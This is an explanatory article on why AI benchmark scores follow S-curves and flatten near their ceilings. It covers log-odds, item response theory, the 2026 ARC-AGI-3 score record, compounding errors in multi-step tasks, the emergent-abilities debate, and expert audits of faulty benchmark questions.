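# Benchmark saturation: why AI test scores follow an S-curve and flatten near the top

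## Bounded scores and the S-shaped record of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, so scores often follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, over the years, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the top. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The upper bend causes most of the arguments because it looks like AI progress is stopping. Sometimes the models really have stopped improving, but sometimes the test just has few questions left that they get wrong.

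### How a score works

On a test of 200 questions, a model that answers 180 correctly scores 90% and has an error rate of 10%. If the next model answers 186 correctly, it scores 93%. That gain of three percentage points sounds small, but the number of mistakes has fallen from 20 to 14, a cut of 30%.

A benchmark's floor is zero if a model has to produce its own answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, because blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. The ceiling is the highest score that a solver that reasons correctly could get. It is 100% in principle, but faulty questions can lower it.

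Log-odds express the same score on a scale with no upper or lower limit. They are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% gives odds of one to one and log-odds of 0; 90% gives nine to one and 2.2; 99% gives log-odds of 4.6; and 99.9% gives 6.9. A gain of three percentage points adds about 0.39 to the log-odds when it starts from 90%, but only about 0.12 when it starts from 50%.

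A benchmark score is also different from the ability that most readers want to know about. If two models each get 98% on a school arithmetic test, but one gets 20% on olympiad problems and the other gets 60%, the second is evidently better at mathematics, though the arithmetic test didn't show the difference. Statisticians use the word capability for the unobserved quantity that they infer from scores like these, which may differ from ability in real work.

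### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A benchmark can now go through the whole S-curve in less than a year. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

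*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result, instead of using plain percent correct. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total ranges from 0% to 100%. A model could therefore finish every level of every game and still score 50% if it took about 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline.

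The designers also worked to keep random play's score near zero. They rejected levels that random button-pressing would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, but were somewhat more lenient with each game's opening level, which serves as a tutorial. In one game, random play wins that level once in 355 tries.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the frontier models (the most capable of their time) with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Scores stayed below 1% in the next round of models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, which scored lower than its predecessor. A plot of the scores in May would have been a flat line near zero.

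Scores then began to rise more steeply. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a strong model. A model would earn roughly that score by finishing only the tutorial level of every five-level game at human efficiency. Claude Opus 5 followed with 30.16%, according to Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for running AI agents. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. By the time ARC Prize released its annual results on December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

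| Successive leaders on the standard setup | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | – | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.3 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (between July and September) | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | 18.5 | 1.5 |

The gains in points grow and then shrink, as they would on an S-curve, but five models from two companies, at uneven intervals, are weak evidence for any exact curve. The log-odds in the last column are also rough, since they treat an efficiency score as a probability of success. Still, they suggest that the ceiling doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Log-odds have no upper limit, yet on the standard setup they rose by about 3 from July to early September and by less than 1 over the longer period from then until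 the December results, so progress slowed in the autumn on this scale too.

The scoring rule might have lengthened the lower bend of the curve, because squaring leaves little credit for inefficient solutions. A model that solved everything at four times the human action count would get about 6%. This probably mattered less than it could have, because the hard part for frontier models is working out a game's mechanics. ARC Prize found that once a model has done that, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency.

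### One model, two places on the curve

All of those scores come from the standard setup, in which every model plays through the same minimal software and carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) argued that this setup held OpenAI's models back. One of the two settings preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other condenses the history when it grows long. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

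ARC Prize now reports results from such an adapted setup alongside the standard ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted setup in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% score along with users' complaints about the model's failures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the widest gap between adapted and standard scores of the three models, at 97.5% and 49.8% in Faisal's account.

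So the same model can score in the middle of the S-curve and at the top of it in the same week, depending on the software around it. Astra solves nearly everything when its reasoning carries over, so much of its remaining room for improvement on the standard setup seems to depend on keeping good notes. This is evidence against treating the standard score as a pure measure of puzzle-solving. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup anyway because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage without special help.

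That worry about special help has some basis. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes early trials in which Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without added software, and 97.1% when it ran inside software that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that software.

GPT-6 Astra's September results also show how a ceiling affects a ranking. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the maximum setting scored highest. On the adapted setup, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, and "high" beat "max". With scores this close together, that reversal is not good evidence that Astra solves puzzles better with less reasoning.

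### Older records

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of static puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The best score in the public contest on the same benchmark rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that the foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

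ImageNet is the older example of scores flattening near the top. It is a dataset of over 14 million images, and the task is to identify what each one shows. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

That gain is about 0.01 in log-odds, so it remains tiny even on a scale that stretches differences near the top. Here again, the cap on percentages cannot fully explain the flattening. Faulty labels may have put the real ceiling not far above 91%, or researchers may have lost interest or run out of ideas. The two figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

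Not every benchmark record is S-shaped, either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the best scores to date on five well-known benchmarks, using data up to the end of 2025. It compares the fits using a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower value is better.

The S-curve fit the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, much better than the straight line did (16.7 against 29.6). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it fit only slightly better (25.9 against 27.0). The straight line fit better on both mathematics benchmarks, narrowly on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and clearly on the competition problems of MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

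With only seven to ten data points per benchmark, these fits cannot establish much. A record can also lack a bend because models already did moderately well when the benchmark appeared, so the slow start happened before anyone was measuring. Bounded scores must eventually flatten if models keep improving, but they need not follow a neat curve before then.

### What counts as saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and it no longer reliably separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow.

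If the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling, the same study calls the benchmark stagnated. ARC-AGI-3 was in roughly that position in the spring of 2026, with every frontier model scoring between 0.1% and 0.5%. A stagnated benchmark can start separating models again when a new kind of model arrives, as ARC-AGI-3 did within months, while a saturated benchmark has little room left to do so.

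People also say "saturated" when they mean that AI has caught up with humans. *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by Contextual AI, a company that builds AI for businesses, describes benchmarks as saturating when the best systems start to surpass human performance. But the human score may be far below the maximum. When Stanford HAI wrote about the Visual Question Answering Challenge, where systems answer open-ended questions about images, the leading model had scored 84.3% and people about 80%. That left almost 16 points nominally available, and models above the human score could still differ from one another.

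The human score on a benchmark can also depend on whether people are scored individually or together. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. The statement "Humans can solve 100% of the tasks" is true only of their combined results.

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual in deliberately tying its maximum score to human performance, which hides any improvement beyond that level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Because the scoring rule limits the credit for beating people, a later model that used half as many actions as Astra would score almost no higher.

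Mastery of the underlying skill is a stronger claim than saturation or human parity. Akhtar and colleagues allow that a saturated benchmark can mean a solved task, provided that the benchmark was a valid measure of the task. ARC Prize declines to call Astra a general intelligence based on its near-perfect score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

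Practice can also raise a score without a matching rise in the general skill. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the puzzle colours only as numbers, with no key to which number stood for which colour. The model still named the right colours in its written reasoning, which is good evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles in training. This does not show how much the familiarity raised its score, and a model that knows a puzzle format well can still have to reason through a new example.

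These distinctions are not enough to determine whether a shrinking gain on a particular benchmark means that the test is running out of room for higher scores or that progress is slowing. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noted minimal improvements over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large ones on others. Whether progress seemed to be slowing therefore depended on which benchmarks one looked at. To tell the two explanations apart, one first has to know what the scores would look like if the models were improving at a steady rate.

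## How steady improvement produces an S-shaped score

If a model's capability rises by the same amount every year, its score on the same test will usually rise by different amounts. Each year's gain depends on how many questions were too hard for the model the year before but are now within its ability.

### A test as a set of thresholds

The simplest account ignores luck and assumes that a model answers a question correctly if its capability is at least as high as the question's difficulty. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, illustrates a single threshold with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once they reach about a metre. A benchmark is like a row of hurdles of different heights, and the score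 is the share the athlete can clear.

Statisticians call the share of questions at or below each level of difficulty the cumulative distribution of difficulty. On the threshold account, this is also the score curve. For example, a test of 100 questions might have eight equally wide bands of difficulty, containing 2, 8, 15, 25, 25, 15, 8 and 2 questions. A model that masters one band a year, starting with the easiest, will score 2%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 98% and 100%. Its annual gain equals the number of questions in the latest band, so the gain rises from 2 points to 25 and falls back to 2, although the model improves at a constant pace.

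The S-shape therefore comes from having more questions in the middle bands of difficulty than at either end. If every band held the same number of questions, the score would rise in a straight line and stop abruptly at 100%. Questions are likely to cluster in the middle when designers aim for a certain difficulty and miss it in both directions, but this isn't guaranteed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that designers pick questions that span a range of difficulty and have clear, checkable answers, rather than drawing them at random from everything they could ask.

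### Adding chance

Real models don't have such clean thresholds. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and it may find one of two equally hard questions easier because it has seen something similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes success as a matter of a hidden score exceeding a threshold. If the hidden score varies, the model has some probability of success at every level of capability. Suppose that the score varies around the model's capability according to a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The probability of success is then

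p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the probability of success, C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. When capability is far above difficulty, the exp term is close to zero and p is close to 1. When capability is far below difficulty, the exp term is huge and p is close to 0. The slope determines how much capability must increase for p to rise from near 0 to near 1.

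This is a standard formula in item response theory, a family of statistical models that use test answers to estimate the ability of the test-takers together with the difficulty of the questions, called items. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) applied it to collections of video games, treating each game as an item and each AI system as a test-taker. They noted that an item can have a negative slope, meaning that better systems do worse on it. A well-chosen set of problems should have no such items.

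Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the formula to whole benchmarks, so p is the expected score and D is the capability at which a model would score 50%. They start from an even simpler assumption than a hidden score, which is that the benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, but stays at 0% while the benchmark is too hard and at 100% once it is too easy. The logistic curve smooths the two corners where the line meets 0% and 100%.

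A benchmark's curve is the average of its questions' curves. Averaging logistic curves with different difficulties generally does not produce an exactly logistic curve, so the formula is an approximation for a whole benchmark. The benchmark's curve can also be exactly logistic without any randomness in the answers, if the model always answers each question correctly above a certain ability and never below it, and these thresholds follow a logistic distribution.

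Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D). The left side is the log-odds of the score, so if a benchmark follows the formula, the log-odds rise steadily when capability does.

### The rate of gain

To find how fast the score rises, write x for a(C − D), so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The derivative of this with respect to x is exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x))². One part of that fraction, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), is p itself. The other part, exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x)), is 1 − p. Each unit of capability adds a units to x, so

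rate of gain = a · p · (1 − p)

The rate is highest at a score of 50%, where it is 0.25a. At 90% it is 0.09a, a little over a third of the maximum, and at 99% it is 0.0099a, about a twenty-fifth. The curve is symmetrical, so the rate is also 0.09a at 10% and 0.0099a at 1%.

Near the top, p is almost 1, so the rate is close to a(1 − p), or a times the error rate. Each unit of capability therefore removes about the same fraction of the remaining mistakes. Near the bottom, the rate is close to a · p, so each unit of capability multiplies the score by about the same factor.

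The following table shows a model whose log-odds rise by 1.1 at every step, which multiplies its odds of success by about three.

| Log-odds | Score | Gain in points | Error rate | Factor by which the error rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 1.2% | – | 98.8% | – |
| −3.3 | 3.6% | 2.3 | 96.4% | 1.02 |
| −2.2 | 10.0% | 6.4 | 90.0% | 1.07 |
| −1.1 | 25.0% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 50.0% | 1.5 |
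| 1.1 | 75.0% | 25.0 | 25.0% | 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 15.0 | 10.0% | 2.5 |
| 3.3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 2.3 | 1.2% | 2.9 |

The last step adds only 2.3 points, yet it cuts mistakes per 1,000 answers from about 36 to 12. The step from 50% to 75% adds more than ten times as many points but only halves the mistakes. The last step would matter most to someone who has to find and fix every mistake, while the middle steps would matter more to someone interested in how many more problems the model can solve.

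### How the questions change the shape

Guessing raises the bottom of the curve. Item response theory handles this with a third number, c, the probability that a test-taker with very low ability answers correctly. The formula becomes

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

On a four-option test, c is 0.25. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. Guessing also lowers the slope at that point from a/4 to a(1 − c)/4, or about 0.19a. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo leave c out for video games because random play is unlikely to earn much.

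Guessing makes early progress hard to see. On a four-option test, a model that knows the answers to 8% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 31%. If the test is short, that is hard to tell from the 25% expected from guessing alone. Guessing also distorts log-odds, which can't fall much below −1.1 on such a test, however weak the model is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, rescales the scores before fitting its curves to correct for this. According to its *Included benchmarks*, random guessing counts as zero, and where faulty questions are known to limit the maximum score, that maximum counts as one.

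The more a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the longer its score takes to climb. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability moves the model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If they range from trivial to very hard, the same gain lets it pass only a few more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on its capability index, which combines results from many tests. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, steeper than the 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

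| Capability index | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. Two models ten index points apart might therefore have similar scores on WeirdML and very different scores on ARC-AGI. Scores on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI can rise suddenly even when capability is growing at an ordinary rate.

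A long tail of very hard questions makes the S-curve asymmetric. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes a common pattern in which most capable models soon solve a large share of the questions, while a small share stays unsolved for a long time and provides much of the information that distinguishes frontier systems. Suppose 100 questions fall into ten bands of increasing difficulty, with 5, 20, 35, 20 and 5 questions in the first five bands and 3 in each of the rest. A model that masters one band a year reaches 85% after five years and needs another five to gain the last 15 points.

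Log-odds don't correct for a tail like this. In the same example, the annual gain in log-odds falls from 1.5 in the third year to less than 0.3 in the sixth, while capability rises steadily. The slower growth in log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn of 2026 could have a similar cause, so it doesn't by itself show that the models were improving more slowly.

A benchmark's scores can level off temporarily around the halfway mark if its questions form two clusters, one easy and one hard. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of textbook exercises, with a difficulty of −4, and research problems, with a difficulty of 4, and every item has a slope of 1. As capability rises from −6 to −2, the score goes from 6% to 44%. It gains only 12 points, to 56%, as capability rises to 2, then climbs to 94% as capability reaches 6. Anyone who saw only the first half of this record would see a complete S-curve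 that levels off near 50%. They might conclude that the remaining questions were impossible or that the models had stopped improving, when in fact the models were still improving but the benchmark had few questions at their level.

### Tasks with many steps

Some tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model cannot repair a mistake, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, which rises to about 95% if its accuracy per step improves to 99.9%.

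This makes the lower part of the S-curve much more abrupt. Suppose a model's accuracy on a single step rises by the equal log-odds increments in the table above, continuing past the table's end. At 75% accuracy per step, the model has less than one chance in a million of completing the 50-step task. At 90.0%, 96.4%, 98.8%, 99.6% and 99.9%, it completes the task 0.5%, 16%, 54%, 82% and 93% of the time. The model goes from almost total failure to success more than half the time in two increments, although its log-odds of getting a single step right rise by the same amount each time.

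The curve is also no longer symmetric. The score rises at a rate of a · n · pⁿ · (1 − p), which is largest when p = n / (n + 1). For a 50-step task, the rate peaks when accuracy per step is about 98% and the task score is about 37%, so the gains start to shrink well before the score reaches 50%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model with step accuracy p can complete tasks of up to ln(s) / ln(p) steps at a given success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps and 99.9% gives about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long, but its score on a benchmark of short questions would hardly change.

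Their experiment also shows that the formula fails when accuracy drops during a task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was completing fewer than half of its runs without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen to half until about turn 69, so the accuracy must have dropped along the way.

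Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting wrong answers in the history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at the same later turn. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. For the others, step failures were not independent, and pⁿ, with p as the first-turn accuracy, was too optimistic.

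Evidence from more varied tasks is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined software and research tasks that the evaluation organisation METR had assembled, measuring each task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. A constant chance of failure per minute of human work fit the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under that rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes half of the one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. After an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord now thinks the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

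Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of data cannot establish such a decline. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks have higher rates than others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will come from tasks with low rates, so the overall curve will look as if failure becomes less likely with time. Zhao also found that a step can be harder simply because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao tested two openly available models on a task with checkable steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the estimated effect on one model and about half on the other.

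*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves for how success falls as tasks get longer, across 36 combinations of model and task type. A curve like pⁿ, where success is repeatedly multiplied by a constant, fit best in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The formula pⁿ is therefore a reasonable first guess for long tasks, but a poor basis for precise predictions about a particular model.

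### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, the AI researcher Jason Wei and his co-authors described what they called emergent abilities, which large language models have and small ones lack. On some tasks, performance stayed near zero or at chance as models grew and then rose sharply, and nobody could predict the rise from the smaller models. The arithmetic of many steps was central to an argument about these abilities that began in 2023.

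Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric could produce these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If the scoring rule gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the score is roughly that probability to the power L, so it stays near zero across a wide range of model sizes before it climbs.

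"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. It compared four GPT-3 models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. Additional test questions showed that even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. A short test can miss this, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

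"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two metrics: exact match with the right answer, and the all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions. By choosing a suitable metric, the paper produced apparent jumps in image models too, where nobody had reported any.

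Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want exact answers. Asked for 15 + 23, a model should answer 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This defends the metric well, but it doesn't conflict with the claim that the underlying ability grows smoothly. Wei also pointed out that performance on some BIG-Bench tasks rose sharply at the same model size even under metrics that award partial credit, which does conflict with that claim.

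Windows on Theory objected instead that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. People often cannot break such a task into predictable parts before they have solved it. So even if they could perfectly forecast a model's average error on text, they might not be able to predict which new tasks it could do.

Critics have also questioned the 2023 paper's statistics. The paper screened BIG-Bench with an "emergence score" that divides the total improvement by a typical difference between successive models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, below the 2023 paper's cut-off, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

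Later experiments looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared task performance with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability the models gave to the right answer had the same threshold. A third metric, the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

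The three original sceptics, working with other researchers, then found that a smoother metric is not enough to make performance predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) started from the log-probability of the right answer to each multiple-choice question. On a set of school science questions, this log-probability was strongly correlated with the computing power used in training for about 90% of the questions. Once they compared the right answer with the wrong options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, only about 40% of the questions still had such a strong correlation. The correlation weakened because the result also depends on how much probability goes to each wrong option, and switching to the Brier score didn't restore it.

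Random variation between training runs explains some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points and tested them on longer addition problems than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that had learned the skill and another that had not. As the models grew, the typical result jumped from failure to success, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them. Most researchers train only one model of each size, so whether they see a jump or a smooth rise would depend on luck.

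The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from studying models' internals. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that small language models gave to the correct next token during training. On a task that required copying an earlier pattern, this probability stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on at each point. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version from before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. Their largest model had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in frontier models.

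*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even if models learn each skill suddenly. When a benchmark covers several hundred skills that models acquire at different times, the jumps can average out into a gradual rise, as in the threshold account. The jumps are easiest to see on tests of one narrow skill.

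### What the derivation assumes

The symmetrical S-curve depends on question difficulties being balanced around the middle and on capability growing steadily. The formula converts a level of capability into a score without using dates, so it would work equally well if capability stood still for three years and then grew twice as fast as before.

Whether capability grows steadily is therefore an empirical question. Ho and colleagues estimated capability from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a statistical model that did not take release dates into account. The estimated capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 in those units, that would add 1.1 to the log-odds each year, the same as one step in the table of equal steps.

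A line with one change of slope also described the data well. The best fit of this kind rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling that the researchers had set as their criterion for an acceleration. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

The logistic formula also defines the units in which improvement is "steady". With a differently shaped S-curve, the same scores would imply different gains in capability, especially near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in log-odds. The single number C is a simplification too, because a model can improve a lot at programming and hardly at all at reading images.

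For these reasons, one benchmark's record is rarely enough to tell whether progress has slowed or the remaining questions are harder. Suppose that a model's successive versions score 50%, 75%, 84%, 90% and 94%. If the benchmark follows the logistic formula, these scores imply that the pace of improvement halved after the second version. But a constant pace could produce the same scores if the benchmark had more very hard questions than the formula assumes. Choosing between these explanations would require examining the questions that the last version still got wrong.

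## What remains in the last few percent

A model near the top of a benchmark can still lose points on questions that are too hard for it, questions it answers correctly only on some attempts, and faulty questions that give no credit for a correct answer. Better models can recover the points lost to difficulty and inconsistency. On a faulty question, though, a better model may score no higher than a weak one, or even lower if the weak one's mistake happened to match a wrong answer key. How far scores can still rise therefore depends on how many of the lost points come from each type of question, which someone has to determine by examining the failed questions.

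### Sorting the mistakes

The easiest way to audit a benchmark is to check the questions that nearly every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams and rechecked each one that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these had wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam. The rest were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see.

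*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering six physics benchmarks. For each problem, a physicist from its subfield first checked whether the problem was well posed and its reference answer correct. If not, the model's failure counted as a benchmark error. If the problem was sound, the physicist compared the model's answer with the reference, allowing for equivalent forms. A correct answer that had received no credit counted as a grading error, and the remaining failures counted as the model's mistakes.

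| Benchmark | Faulty problem or reference answer | Grading fault | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 |

HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Only 19 of the 308 apparent errors, or 6%, were the model's. One of the grading faults was on a PHYBench problem that asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The reference answer was √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader compared how they were written and gave zero.

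Faults like this also distorted the ranking. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% on PHYBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. Both scored about 90% with a better grader and without the faulty questions.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because on four of the benchmarks the researchers reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, then removed those they judged faulty. On HLE-Physics this cut the set from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, even if nothing was wrong with them. The increase therefore can't confirm that the physicists judged the questions correctly.

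CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is a better test because the physicists repaired its questions where they could. They kept 49 of the 50 questions, repairing 29, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added a missing assumption, which might have made a problem slightly easier, although Ansari and colleagues tried to keep the physics equally demanding.

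Reviewers who know that a model failed a question may be too quick to blame the question. To reduce this bias, *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, mixed questions that all twelve tested models had missed with some that had split the leading models and some that every model had solved. The auditor did not see which group a question came from or how the models had answered, and had to choose its own answer before judging the answer key. It flagged 125 of 612 questions. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

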